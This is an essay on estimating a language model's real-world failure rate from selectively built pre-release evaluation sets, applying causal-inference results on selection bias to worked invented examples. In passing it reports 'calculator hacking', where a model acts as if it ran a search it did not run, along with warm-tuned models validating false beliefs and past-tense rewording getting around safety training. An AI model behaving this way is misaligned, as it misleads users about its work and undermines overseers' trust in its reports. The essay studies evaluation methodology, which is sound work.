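# Estimating a Model's Deployment Failure Rate from Selected Pre-Deployment Evaluations

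## The failure rate in deployment and the sample an evaluation provides

Before a company releases a language model, its staff usually run the model on a prepared set of inputs, called the evaluation set, and count how often it does something wrong, such as inventing a fact or helping with a crime. After release, the model responds to different inputs, called deployment traffic, which come from users and other software. The deployment failure rate is the share of the model's responses to that traffic that count as failures of some defined kind. Someone deciding whether a model is fit for release would like to know this rate, but the evaluation directly measures only the failure rate on the evaluation set.

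Apart from chance, a model's failure rate on an evaluation would match its failure rate in deployment if the evaluation set were a random sample of deployment traffic, but it rarely is. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the industry's usual tests as a mix of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts, and real user prompts selected for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias. Economists and epidemiologists have studied it for decades, and their theory gives exact conditions under which a selected sample determines a rate in the whole population.

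The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that results on pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. The gap arises partly because many benchmarks measure the wrong thing. A multiple-choice format, for instance, lets a model reach correct answers by shortcuts. The report also describes cases in which the test inputs missed what happened in use. Models that developers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.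 Testers also cannot foresee every input. Putting a harmful request into the past tense, for example, got around some models' safety training. These examples show that a gap exists, but not how large it is for a given model or when a developer could correct for it.

### The quantity to estimate

Write h for one deployment input, meaning everything the model has in front of it when it produces a response, including earlier turns of the conversation. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same h can lead to a failure on one run and an acceptable answer on the next. Let p(m, h) be the probability that model m fails on h, and let D(h) be the share of deployment traffic that h makes up. The deployment failure rate of m is then

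R(m) = Σ D(h) × p(m, h),

where the sum runs over all inputs h that occur in deployment. It is an average of failure probabilities, with each input counted as often as users really send it.

Failure rates can be very small. One failure that Williams and colleagues tracked is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 sampled responses from GPT-5.4, or about one in 2,800.

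Both parts of the formula matter, and an evaluation can estimate one well and the other poorly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimated p(m, h) for single harmful queries, then had another model reword each query 25 times. The rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by as much as several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one phrasing is of little use for estimating R(m). *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran each model 9,000 times over 90 prompts, averaged the prompts' failure rates, and multiplied by the expected number of queries to forecast incidents at deployment scale. The paper notes that this assumes failures occur independently under fixed conditions. The forecast also requires the average failure rate over those 90 prompts to equal the average over deployment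 traffic, and repeating the prompts more often does not make that true.

*New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of publication AI 800-3 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across a wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that universe. Neither quantity is 1 − R(m), because even the wider universe consists of questions like those in the benchmark, and users may mostly ask about something else.

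### A running example

Suppose deployment inputs come in three kinds, and a model has a fixed failure rate on each. The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that makes safety evaluation hard, in which the model fails often on rare inputs.

| Kind of input | Share of deployment traffic | Share of evaluation set | Model's failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 98% | 20% | 0.01% |
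| Borderline | 1.9% | 40% | 1% |
| Attack | 0.1% | 40% | 20% |

The raw evaluation score is 0.2 × 0.01% + 0.4 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% ≈ 8.4%. Attack prompts account for 8 of those 8.4 percentage points. They make up 40% of the evaluation set but only 0.1% of the inputs that users send, so the score is far too high as an estimate of R(m), even though it is correct for the evaluation set.

### Identifiability, estimation and measurement

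Three things can go wrong between an evaluation score and the deployment failure rate, and they call for different remedies.

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the available data, together with the stated assumptions, determines its value uniquely. In other words, unlimited data of the same kind would be enough to know it. In the running example, suppose the developer knows the exact failure rate on each kind of input but knows nothing about how common each kind is in deployment traffic. R(m) could then be anywhere from 0.01%, if all the traffic were ordinary, to 20%, if all of it were attacks. More test prompts in the same proportions would not narrow this range.

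Estimation concerns the error that comes from a finite sample. With 1,000 prompts drawn at random in the proportions 20/40/40, a 95% confidence interval around the score runs from roughly 6.7% to 10.1%. With 100,000 prompts, it narrows to about 8.2% to 8.6%. Both intervals are valid for the mixture in the evaluation set, but the narrower one is not better evidence about the failure rate in deployment.

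*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small amount of selection biased the estimates. The researchers made responses that a participant had rejected about twice as likely as others to enter the labelled sample, then computed estimates as if the sample were random. With 5% of the data labelled, the correlation between inclusion in the sample and the outcome was only 0.029 in magnitude, and the bias matched that of a typical online opt-in survey. If the true rejection rate were 10%, a sample selected this way would give an estimate of about 18%, and ten times as much data would only narrow the interval around 18%.

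Random sampling lets an evaluator skip the question of identifiability. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark scores can support, inferring a model's expected error requires that the test data be a random sample from an underlying population or meet a comparable assumption. The sample must also be large enough, and how large depends on the inference.

Measurement concerns whether the grader, meaning the person, program or model that decides what counts as a failure, labels each response correctly. The labels depend first on how failure is defined. In the 90-prompt study above, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its responses, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%. The comparison between the two models therefore depended on whether the researchers counted gibberish, non-refusals or both as failures. A grader can also err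 systematically. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model acting as judge that favours long answers. Without unbiased human labels, the true effect of a design change on users is not identifiable from the judge's scores, and judging more examples only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Bad measurement can therefore prevent identification even when the inputs are a perfect random sample. For now, we assume that the grader is right.

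### How developers build evaluation sets

Developers mostly get their test inputs by choosing them, keeping ones that caused failures, or using an existing benchmark. They often do all three for a single release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, has examples of each.

The developer chose difficult medical, legal and financial prompts for its "high stakes" set for factual errors. It also deliberately made a fairness test of more than 600 prompts an order of magnitude harder than standard traffic. These inputs reflect what the developer worries about, which depends more on the severity of a failure than on its frequency.

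Other evaluation sets are filtered for cases where earlier models failed. For another factuality test, OpenAI used conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It built its Production Benchmarks from real conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. On these, GPT-5.5 Instant gave disallowed output in about 30% of the gore cases and 19% of the sexual content cases. OpenAI does not present such figures as deployment rates. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning that error rates on this type of set "are not representative of average production traffic". The sets are meant to track progress between models once easier tests have saturated, and they may do that well without determining R(m).

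Existing benchmarks are the convenient option. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 Instant on HealthBench, a health evaluation, and on 108 questions about laboratory protocols that it adapted from a dataset by the research organisation FutureHouse. The makers of each benchmark had already selected what to include. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) describes a benchmark as the part of a population that its construction keeps. Some benchmarks keep items by a fixed rule and others by the outputs of a panel of models. A fixed rule excludes some items with certainty, and no reweighting of the kept items can account for them. This is called a lack of overlap between the population and the sample, meaning that some kinds of input occur in deployment but have no chance of being in the evaluation set.

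### Describing selection with graphs

To reason about all these cases at once, theorists use a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The graph for the running example has four variables. K is the kind of input, M is the model that answers it, and Y equals 1 if the response is a failure. S, the selection indicator, equals 1 if an input enters the evaluation set and 0 otherwise. The kind of input affects both the chance of failure and the developer's decision to include the input, so arrows run from K to Y and from K to S. An arrow also runs from M to Y.

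Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. In the example, inclusion and failure are strongly associated overall because the developer favours attack prompts and the model often fails on them. If the developer picked from the attack prompts without regard to how hard each was, the association disappears among those prompts, and Y is independent of S given K.

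The rule for reading such independences off a graph is d-separation. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path through it if at least one of the path's two arrows at that variable leads away from it. The only path between S and Y here is S ← K → Y, and both arrows lead away from K, so fixing K blocks the path and d-separates S from Y.

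A collider is a variable on a path with both neighbouring arrows pointing into it. Unlike a non-collider, it blocks the path when left alone, and fixing it or one of its effects opens the path. Suppose a team keeps an input either because it is an attack or because an earlier model failed on it. Even if attacks and earlier failures were unrelated in traffic, they are related among the kept inputs, because any kept input that is not an attack must be one on which the earlier model failed. Everyone who analyses an evaluation set looks only at inputs with S = 1, and so fixes S whether they mean to or not.

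P(Y = 1 | M = m) is the failure rate on the inputs that model m received, whereas P(Y = 1 | do(M = m)) is the failure rate if every input were sent to m. The do-operator indicates that M is set rather than observed. If a company's software passes only hard questions to its largest model, that model can have the highest observed failure rate and still be the best choice for every question.

### Why randomising the model does not help

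That last case is an example of confounding, in which a common cause affects both the treatment and the outcome. Here the treatment is the choice of model, and the difficulty of the question affects both which model answers and whether the answer is good. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, contrast this with selection bias, which arises when the treatment, the outcome or one of their causes affects whether a case gets into the data. In their example, a study of job training, people with higher incomes report their earnings more often. Assigning the training by lottery would remove confounding but not the uneven reporting.

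A pre-deployment evaluation is in the same position as the lottery. The evaluator decides which model answers each test input, and can run every model on every input, so no arrow points into M and there is no confounding. The evaluation measures P(Y = 1 | do(M = m), S = 1). If releasing the model leaves the traffic unchanged, the deployment failure rate is P(Y = 1 | do(M = m)), which does not condition on S. Randomising M does not affect the arrow from K to S.

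The difference can change which of two models looks safer. Suppose the running example includes a second model that fails on 0.05% of ordinary inputs, 0.5% of borderline ones and 10% of attacks. It fails on 4.2% of the evaluation set, half the first model's 8.4%, and that comparison is valid for that set. In deployment, however, the second model would fail more often overall, with about 39 more failures on ordinary requests and only about 20 fewer on the other two kinds in every 100,000 inputs.

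Li found a reversal of this sort in a real benchmark, WN18RR, which tests how well models predict missing links between word meanings. On one standard metric, the model DistMult beat ConvE among the candidate answers that the benchmark kept, but ConvE beat DistMult once Li restored the candidates left out when the benchmark was built. This was the only reversal in 15 comparisons, and it disappeared when Li reweighted the excluded candidates to resemble the kept ones in how many links they had. The result is evidence that reversals can happen, but it is rather weak evidence of how often they do.

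An evaluator would have trouble noticing any of this from the test results alone. Bareinboim and colleagues note that selection bias can rarely be detected from the data. The running example shows why, since the evaluation would return the same 8.4% whether attacks made up one in ten user inputs or one in a million.

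## When a selected sample determines a population rate

Test results alone rarely reveal selection bias, so a developer who wants to correct for it needs to know something about how the test inputs entered the evaluation set. In *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) worked out what knowledge is enough to recover the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome between two groups. In 2014, Bareinboim and colleagues did the same for conditional probabilities, which include failure rates. The 2014 paper does not cover pre-release evaluation of AI models, so the applications to evaluations below are derived from its theorems.

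### The definition of recoverability

The target in the 2014 paper is P(y|x), the probability of an outcome y given x. For an evaluation, y is a failure and x is the model m, so the target is m's failure rate over all deployment inputs. The analyst has P(v|S=1), the joint distribution of all measured variables v among the selected cases, and a causal graph that includes S and shows what affects selection.

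P(y|x) is s-recoverable if, for every two probability distributions P₁ and P₂ that are compatible with the graph,

P₁(v | S = 1) = P₂(v | S = 1) > 0 implies P₁(y | x) = P₂(y | x).

The definition requires that if two possible worlds, P₁ and P₂, would produce the same data for the evaluator, they also have the same failure rate. If even one pair has the same data but different failure rates, the rate is unrecoverable, because the evaluator cannot tell from the data which world is real. The definition treats P(v|S=1) as known exactly, so it ignores estimation error.

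### Recovery from the evaluation set alone

Theorem 1 covers the case in which only the selected sample is available. P(y|x) is then s-recoverable if and only if X d-separates Y from S in the graph.

The "if" half is easy: if selection is independent of failure given x, then P(y|x) = P(y|x, S=1), and the raw score needs no correction. The "only if" half is more surprising. When the independence fails, this equation fails too, but another derivation might still recover P(y|x) from the selected data. In causal inference, for example, an effect can be recoverable even when the standard method of adjusting for confounders is unavailable. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that no such derivation exists here.

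Two hypothetical worlds show why. In World A, the model fails on 0.1% of inputs, and the developer keeps every failure but only 1% of the non-failures. In World B, the model fails on 9.1% of inputs, and the developer keeps a random 1.1% of them all.

| Per million deployment inputs | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | 1,000 | 90,992 |
| Non-failures | 999,000 | 909,008 |
| Failures kept | 1,000 | 1,000 |
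| Non-failures kept | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Evaluation score | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The two evaluation sets are identical, but the true failure rate in World B is 91 times that in World A. Knowing the total number of inputs would not help the developer tell the two worlds apart, since both keep 10,990 out of a million. In general, the odds of failure in the evaluation set equal the true odds multiplied by the probability of keeping a failure divided by the probability of keeping a non-failure. This ratio of probabilities is 100 in World A and 1 in World B. If it could be any positive number, the same score would fit every true rate strictly between 0 and 100%.

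The paper's proof uses the same method. It starts with a world where the outcome affects selection, then builds a second world without that influence, whose whole population matches the first world's selected sample. Suppose the outcome has probability 1/2 in the first world, where cases with the outcome enter the sample with probability α and cases without it enter with probability β. In the second world the outcome then has probability α/(α+β), which differs from 1/2 whenever α and β differ. Bareinboim and colleagues repeated the construction for every way S and Y can stay connected given X, including through a chain of intermediate variables or a shared cause.

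In the running example, the shared cause is K, the kind of input. Fixing only the model leaves the path through K open, so by Theorem 1 the evaluation alone does not determine R(m). If we also fix K, then by the same theorem we can recover the failure rate on each kind of input without any correction. For example, the 20% failure rate on attacks in the evaluation set is also the failure rate on attacks in deployment.

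Looking at a narrower group of inputs can also make the estimate worse. Suppose a safety filter flags any prompt that is long or contains risky vocabulary, and the developer wants the failure rate among flagged prompts. Half of all prompts are long and a tenth contain risky vocabulary, independently of each other. The model fails on 20% of prompts with risky vocabulary and never on the rest. The developer keeps 90% of long prompts and 10% of short ones. Length has no effect on failure, so the overall score of 2% is correct. Among flagged prompts, the evaluation gives 2.2% when the true rate is 3.6%. This estimate is too low because the filter flags short prompts only for risky vocabulary, and the developer has discarded 90% of them. In graph terms, the flag is a collider, and conditioning on it opens the path S ← length → flag ← vocabulary → Y.

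### Adding data about deployment traffic

In the running example, the evaluation lacks only the mix of inputs, which a developer may be able to get elsewhere. Bareinboim and colleagues use the term "external data" for unselected measurements of some variables in the whole population, such as an age distribution from a census. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which external data and the selected sample together determine the population rate.

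Let C be a set of features that the analyst measures in the selected sample together with X and Y, and in the population together with X. If Y is independent of S given C and X, then P(y|x) is s-recoverable as

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, S = 1) × P(c | x),

where the sum runs over the values c of C. The proof takes two lines. P(y|x) is always the average of P(y|x, c) over the distribution of c given x. Because selection has nothing to do with failure once c and x are known, P(y|x, c) equals P(y|x, c, S=1), which the evaluation measures. We can call such a C a set of separating features.

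In the running example, K is a separating feature, and the external data are the shares of the three kinds in traffic.

| Kind of input | Failure rate in evaluation | Share of deployment traffic | Failures per 100,000 deployment inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.01% | 98% | 9.8 |
| Borderline | 1% | 1.9% | 19 |
| Attack | 20% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Total | | | 48.8 |

The deployment failure rate is about 49 per 100,000, or 0.049%, so the raw score of 8.4% was about 170 times too high. The correction also changes each input type's share of the failures. Attacks produced 95% of failures in the evaluation but produce only 41% in deployment. Ordinary inputs contributed almost nothing to the raw score but account for a fifth of deployment failures.

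Importance weighting does the same calculation one prompt at a time. A prompt's importance weight is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the evaluation sample. The weight is 0.98/0.2 = 4.9 for an ordinary prompt, 0.0475 for a borderline one and 0.0025 for an attack. The weighted average of failures is again 49 per 100,000.

Large weights make the estimate unstable, even though the rate is identifiable. An evaluation with 1,000 prompts in these proportions contains 200 ordinary ones. The model would fail on none of them 98% of the time, so the estimate would leave out ordinary failures entirely. A single failure on an ordinary prompt would add 490 per 100,000 to the estimate, ten times the true total.

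The formula takes P(c|x), the mix of inputs that reach model m, from external data, but no such traffic exists before release, so the developer has to use the mix from current traffic instead. The selection-backdoor criterion, another result in the 2014 paper, gives conditions for this kind of substitution.

### What Theorem 2 demands of a developer

The developer must record C the same way in the evaluation set and in deployment traffic. Suppose staff label the evaluation prompts by hand but sort traffic with a classifier that mistakes 1% of ordinary inputs for attacks. Real attacks are so rare that the misclassified ordinary inputs far outnumber them. The apparent share of attacks rises from 0.1% to 1.08%, and the estimate rises from 49 to about 245 failures per 100,000.

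How hard it is to determine a population rate from a selected sample depends on where the test inputs came from. *Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information* (Boeken, de Kroon and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes selection bias from missing data. With missing data, the analyst has a row for every case but lacks some of the outcomes. A developer that draws test inputs from its own traffic logs is in this position, since it can compute the features of the inputs it left out and estimate the probability of selection directly. With selection bias, the analyst has no rows for the unselected cases. A developer that writes its own prompts is in this second position and needs a separate sample of traffic.

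C must also separate failure from selection. In the running example, this means that the developer's prompts of each kind are no harder or easier for the model than users' prompts of that kind. Suppose the developer's ordinary prompts are simpler than users', so the model fails on 0.01% of the developer's but 0.1% of users'. The true rate is then 137 per 100,000, while the formula still returns 49. I expect such errors to matter most for the common inputs, because they carry nearly all the weight in the formula.

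No test on the evaluation data can settle whether the separation holds. Boeken and colleagues point out that independences of this type are usually untestable, because nobody has observed outcomes for the unselected cases. Drawing the causal graph does not make the assumption testable, but it makes it explicit enough for others to dispute. Boeken and colleagues add that evaluating on an unbiased random sample, where possible, is much more reliable than correcting a biased one.

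The final requirement is overlap, which Boeken and colleagues write as P(S=1|X, C) > 0. If the developer in the running example had tested no borderline prompts, the failure rate on 1.9% of traffic would be unknown. That share of traffic is 39 times the failure rate the developer is trying to estimate.

Simulations in the same paper give some idea of what happens where overlap ends. They compared methods for predicting the outcome on 27,500 generated data sets in which a feature like C separated the outcome from selection. When selection depended on the predictor X, importance weighting had a mean squared error of 1.29 within the range of X that the selected data covered and 13.75 beyond it. A method that first modelled the outcome from X and C, then averaged over the external data, had errors of 1.46 and 2.89, respectively. It extrapolated better because C predicted the outcome well in these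 simulations, which may not be true for rare failures.

Dividing inputs more finely, by topic, language, length and apparent intent, makes separation more plausible because test prompts and user prompts within a group are more likely to be alike. But it makes overlap less likely, because each split raises the chance that some group in traffic has no test prompts. In the extreme case, grouping inputs by their exact text gives nearly perfect separation and almost no overlap.

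### Finding separating features

If C is the full set of variables that directly affect selection, it always separates S from Y. A developer may not be able to measure all of these variables in traffic, but Bareinboim and colleagues show that other sets can also separate S from Y. Suppose a contractor collects attack prompts from certain internet forums, and the forum affects failure only through how a prompt disguises its request. Traffic logs contain the prompt but not the forum it came from, so the developer can record the type of disguise in both the evaluation sample and traffic. Conditioning on the disguise blocks the path S ← forum → disguise → Y, as conditioning on the forum would.

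With 20 candidate features, there are more than a million possible sets to try, but Theorem 3 shows that the analyst needs to test only one. That set contains every feature that is measured in both the selected sample and the population and is an ancestor of Y, S or X, meaning that it affects at least one of these variables directly or through others. If this set, together with X, d-separates S from Y, it is a valid C. Otherwise, no set of the available features is valid.

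One test is enough because the largest set of ancestors separates if any set does. Fixing an extra variable can open a path through a collider, so this requires a proof, which has two steps. First, any separating set still separates after the analyst drops the variables that are not ancestors. Second, among the ancestors, d-separation is equivalent to ordinary separation in a related graph without arrows, where fixing more variables can block paths but never open them. The largest set is rarely the best one to use, because more features mean less overlap, so in practice the analyst would then look for a smaller set that still separates.

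### Going beyond Theorem 2

Suppose K separates failure from selection, and the developer knows the mix of languages in traffic but not how common attacks are. It might try to estimate the missing shares in the formula by taking the share of attacks within each language from the evaluation set and averaging over the languages in traffic.

Bareinboim and colleagues considered a recursive procedure that tries all chains of this kind and can also split a joint probability into factors and recover each one separately. Theorem 4 shows that, if the external data include X but not Y, the procedure recovers P(y|x) only when Theorem 2 already does. The language example shows why. Taking the share of attacks from the evaluation set is valid only if, within each language, selection is unrelated to whether an input is an attack. In that case, language alone separates failure from selection, so the developer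 does not need K.

Theorem 4 rules out only one family of methods, so it does not prove that Theorem 2's condition is necessary. The paper states that a method outside this family might work when the condition fails. A developer who has external data but cannot find a separating set therefore has good reason to be pessimistic, but does not have a proof of impossibility like the one in Theorem 1.

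The proviso about Y matters because population data on failures provide another way to determine the rate. Suppose a random audit of a released model gives its overall failure rate, but not the rate by language. The developer also has a sample of failures and a sample of non-failures, both chosen without regard to language. These samples give the mix of languages in each group, and the developer can combine them with the audited rate using Bayes' rule to get the failure rate in each language. This helps with models already in use, but a new model has no such audit before release.

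Developers often have several data sets, each selected differently. The program *do-search*, described in *Causal Effect Identification from Multiple Incomplete Data Sources* (2019), takes a graph and a list of the available distributions and searches for a recovery formula. In one example, it finds a formula without any unselected data, using one data set subject to two kinds of selection and another subject to only one of them.

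### What "complete" means

A criterion for recoverability is complete if, whenever it fails, no method can recover the quantity from the same data and assumptions. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019) explain in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* that the only options then are to strengthen the assumptions or get different data. Theorem 1 is complete in this sense, so a developer whose evaluation fails its test cannot solve the problem by finding a better estimator.

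Similar results hold for causal effects. Correa, Tian and Bareinboim (2018), in *Identification of Causal Effect in the Presence of Selection Bias*, proved that an existing algorithm is complete, meaning that it finds every recoverable effect, when all the data come from the selected sample. They also gave a more powerful algorithm for use with external data, but did not establish whether it is complete.

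Completeness rules out less than it seems to, because s-recoverability requires success for every population distribution compatible with the graph. Evans and Didelez (2015), in *Recovering from Selection Bias using Marginal Structure in Discrete Models*, require success only for almost all of them, which they call generic identifiability. They consider a study that selects people by whether they have a disease, and measures a genetic variant and an environmental exposure that are independent in the population. In their numerical example, half of each disease group has the variant and half has the exposure. The two match (both present or both absent) in 80% of people in one group and 40% in the other. Independence in the population requires them to match in 50% of people overall, so the first group must make up a quarter of the population, which reveals how common the disease is even though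 the study selected people by disease status.

The same reasoning would apply to prompts selected based on failure, if two features of prompts were independent in traffic. It fails in exceptional cases, such as when neither feature is related to failure, and it can also give two possible failure rates. It looks impractical for rare failures because non-failures make up nearly all of traffic, so their features are already almost independent, and even a slight correlation between the features in traffic would distort the estimate.

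### What stronger assumptions can buy

Theorems 1 to 4 use only qualitative knowledge of what affects what. Bareinboim and colleagues contrast this with two other kinds of assumption, one of which is knowledge of the selection probabilities. If a developer in World A knew it had kept every failure and 1% of non-failures, it could count each non-failure 100 times and recover the true rate of 0.1%.

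The other kind concerns the mathematical form of the relationships, and the best-known example is the economist James Heckman's correction from the 1970s. As Hünermund and Bareinboim describe it, Heckman studied women's wages in a sample of 2,253 working women interviewed in 1967. A woman's wage is observable only if she works, and she works only if the wage on offer exceeds the lowest she would accept. In simplified form, the model has two equations:

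selected if Zδ − η > 0, and wage = xβ + Zγ + ε.

Here x is hours worked, Z stands for social and economic characteristics, and η and ε are unobserved. If η and ε are correlated, working women are unrepresentative in a way that Z does not capture, and there is no separating set. Heckman assumed that the relationships are linear and the unobserved terms jointly normal. His method first estimates each woman's probability of working from Z, using data on women with and without jobs. It then uses this probability to calculate the expected ε among those who work, and adds that as a term to the wage equation. Hünermund and Bareinboim note that one cannot correct for selection in this model without assumptions about functional form.

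*Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) generalises the idea. It shows that the average treatment effect can be identified from selected data if and only if any two candidates with different effects, within the families of distributions an analyst is willing to consider, produce different selected data. Some continuous families, including the normal, meet this condition even when selection depends on the outcome in an unknown way, as long as the probability of selection never falls below a fixed positive level. In a test on health records, the paper's estimators greatly reduced the bias but did not remove it, even though the outcomes were simulated to fit the theory.

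These results are of little use when a failure is a yes-or-no event, because the distribution of a yes-or-no variable has no shape to make assumptions about. Worlds A and B are both valid distributions for such a variable. A developer could instead have a grader give each response a continuous harmfulness score, assume the scores are normally distributed, and count scores above a threshold as failures.

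Even then, identifiability may help very little. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 0 or 1. If the mean is 0, the filter keeps every response that scores above 0.5, and keeps lower ones with a probability that falls exponentially with the score to a minimum of 1%. If the mean is 1, the filter is mirrored around 0.5 and favours low scores. The selected scores then have practically the same distribution in both cases, except in extreme regions that contain fewer than one in a million of the selected responses. If a response fails when it scores above 3, the failure rate is 0.13% when the mean is 0 and 2.3% when it is 1.

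## Recovering a causal effect: what releasing a new model changes

Theorem 2 requires the mix of inputs that will reach the new model, but before release a developer has only the mix that reaches the current one. Whether the current mix is good enough is a causal question, because releasing a model is an intervention that sets M to m. The target becomes P(Y = 1 | do(M = m)). Most research on such questions concerns medicine, economics and general statistics, so the applications to AI models below are derivations from its results.

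### The selection-backdoor criterion

Bareinboim and colleagues give a condition under which old traffic is good enough. Let X be the treatment, here the choice of model, and let Z be a set of recorded features. Z⁺ contains the features in Z that the treatment does not affect, and Z⁻ contains those that it does affect, directly or through other variables. Z satisfies the selection-backdoor criterion if:

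1. Z⁺ blocks every backdoor path from X to Y, meaning every path that starts with an arrow into X.
2. X and Z⁺ together block every path between Z⁻ and Y.
3. X and Z together block every path between S and Y.
4. The selected data include X, Y and Z, and the external data include Z.

If all four conditions hold, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z, S = 1) × P(z),

where the sum runs over the values z of Z.

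Condition 1 deals with confounding, which a pre-release evaluation avoids. Condition 3 requires separating features, as Theorem 2 does. Condition 2 is new and allows a feature affected by the treatment to stay in Z only if it carries no further information about the outcome.

The formula ends in P(z) instead of the P(c|x) in Theorem 2, so the external data need not record X, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out. A developer's existing traffic logs are therefore enough, even though the new model handled none of that traffic. In the running example, K (the kind of input) meets all four conditions as long as the release does not change what users ask. The estimate of 49 failures per 100,000 inputs is then correct for the new model, although the input shares come from the old model's traffic.

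### When users adapt to the model

The release may well change what users ask. A model that writes better code could attract more programmers, and people who want help with a crime could return once they hear that the new model refuses less often. The graph then has an arrow from M to K, which puts K on a path from the model to failure, M → K → Y. This moves K into Z⁻, and condition 2 fails because the kind of input still affects failure after we fix the model.

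Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with this pattern. Adjusting for a variable W is improper because the treatment affects W and W remains connected to the outcome. This is true even though W separates the outcome from selection and nothing confounds the treatment and outcome.

The correct formula when users adapt is

P(y | do(m)) = Σ P(y | m, k, S = 1) × P(k | do(m)).

The last term is the mix of inputs after m is released, which does not exist yet. For example, suppose the new model fails less often than the old one on every kind of input but attracts more borderline requests and attacks. The numbers are again invented.

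| Kind of input | Old model's failure rate | New model's failure rate | Share of traffic before release | Share of traffic after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.02% | 0.01% | 98% | 96.5% |
| Borderline | 1.5% | 1% | 1.9% | 3% |
| Attack | 30% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Failures per 100,000 inputs | | | 78 (old model) | 140 (new model) |

The developer would predict 49 failures per 100,000 inputs from the evaluation and the old traffic, an improvement on the old model's 78. The actual rate is 140 because users adapt to the new model. If they did not adapt, the rate would be 49, but the evaluation results and the old traffic would be the same. The developer therefore cannot recover the rate from the available data.

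Users can also change what they send within a kind of input. If attackers rewrite their prompts to exploit the new model's weaknesses, its failure rate on attacks will exceed the 20% measured in the evaluation, and the estimate will be too low even if it uses the correct mix of kinds.

Conversations raise the same problem even if users start them as before. An input, as defined earlier, includes the previous turns, so the input at the second turn contains the model's first reply. Changing the model changes that reply, and often what the user writes next. Only the opening message can be unaffected by the model. A developer who weights whole conversation histories by their frequency in old logs therefore adjusts for a variable on the path from model to failure.

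Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, show what data would solve this. In their example, a bank wants to know the effect of income on loan default but sees defaults only for loans it issued. Income affects spending, which helps to separate default from the decision to issue a loan. Hafer and Marx prove that variables affected by the treatment can be used to correct for selection, even if they lie on the path to the outcome, as long as unselected data include both these variables and the treatment for each case. The bank needs income and spending data for people in general, including those without loans, but not whether they would have defaulted.

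The equivalent for a developer is a random sample of the inputs that reach the new model, with no need to grade the responses. The developer could get one from a staged release by giving the new model to a random 1% of users, then measure how their requests changed and combine this with failure rates from the evaluation set. I think this is a promising use of a small release, because sorting inputs by kind takes far less data than counting rare failures. The trial would miss user adaptation that takes longer than the trial or depends on everyone having access, such as attackers sharing a working prompt.

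### What the estimate means with inputs held fixed

An estimate that uses old traffic still answers a well-defined question: how often would the new model fail on the inputs that the old model received? The change in the failure rate from old model m′ to new model m splits exactly into two parts:

R(m) − R(m′) = Σ D_old(k) × [p(m, k) − p(m′, k)] + Σ [D_new(k) − D_old(k)] × p(m, k).

Here D_old and D_new are the input shares before and after release, and p(m, k) is model m's failure rate on kind k. The first sum is the change in failures on fixed inputs, and the second is the change due to users sending different inputs. In the example, the first is −29 per 100,000 and the second is +91, for a total of +62.

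The fixed-input estimate is the right one for deciding which model handles existing requests better. It is also a reasonable forecast if the new model differs little from the old one. But it is a poor basis for a claim about total harm when the release adds an ability that people might misuse, because the new ability gives them a reason to change what they ask. The error can be large even when few inputs change. If one in a thousand inputs changes from an ordinary request to an attack, the rate rises by 20 per 100,000, or 41% of the original estimate.

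### Experiments with users instead of prompts

Another approach is to let people respond to the new model during the test. The theory comes from *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025), which studies experiments on selected participants. The paper uses a twin network, a graph with two copies of each variable, one for the actual world and one for a world in which the experimenter sets the treatment. Both worlds share the same unobserved causes. If features Z separate selection in the actual world from the outcome in the experimental world, averaging the experimental results over Z's distribution in the population gives the correct effect.

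In one simulation, researchers test a pneumonia drug. Half of all patients are severely ill, but severe cases enter the trial with probability 70% and mild ones with probability 30%, so 70% of participants are severe cases. Weighting the two groups equally corrects for the excess of severe cases.

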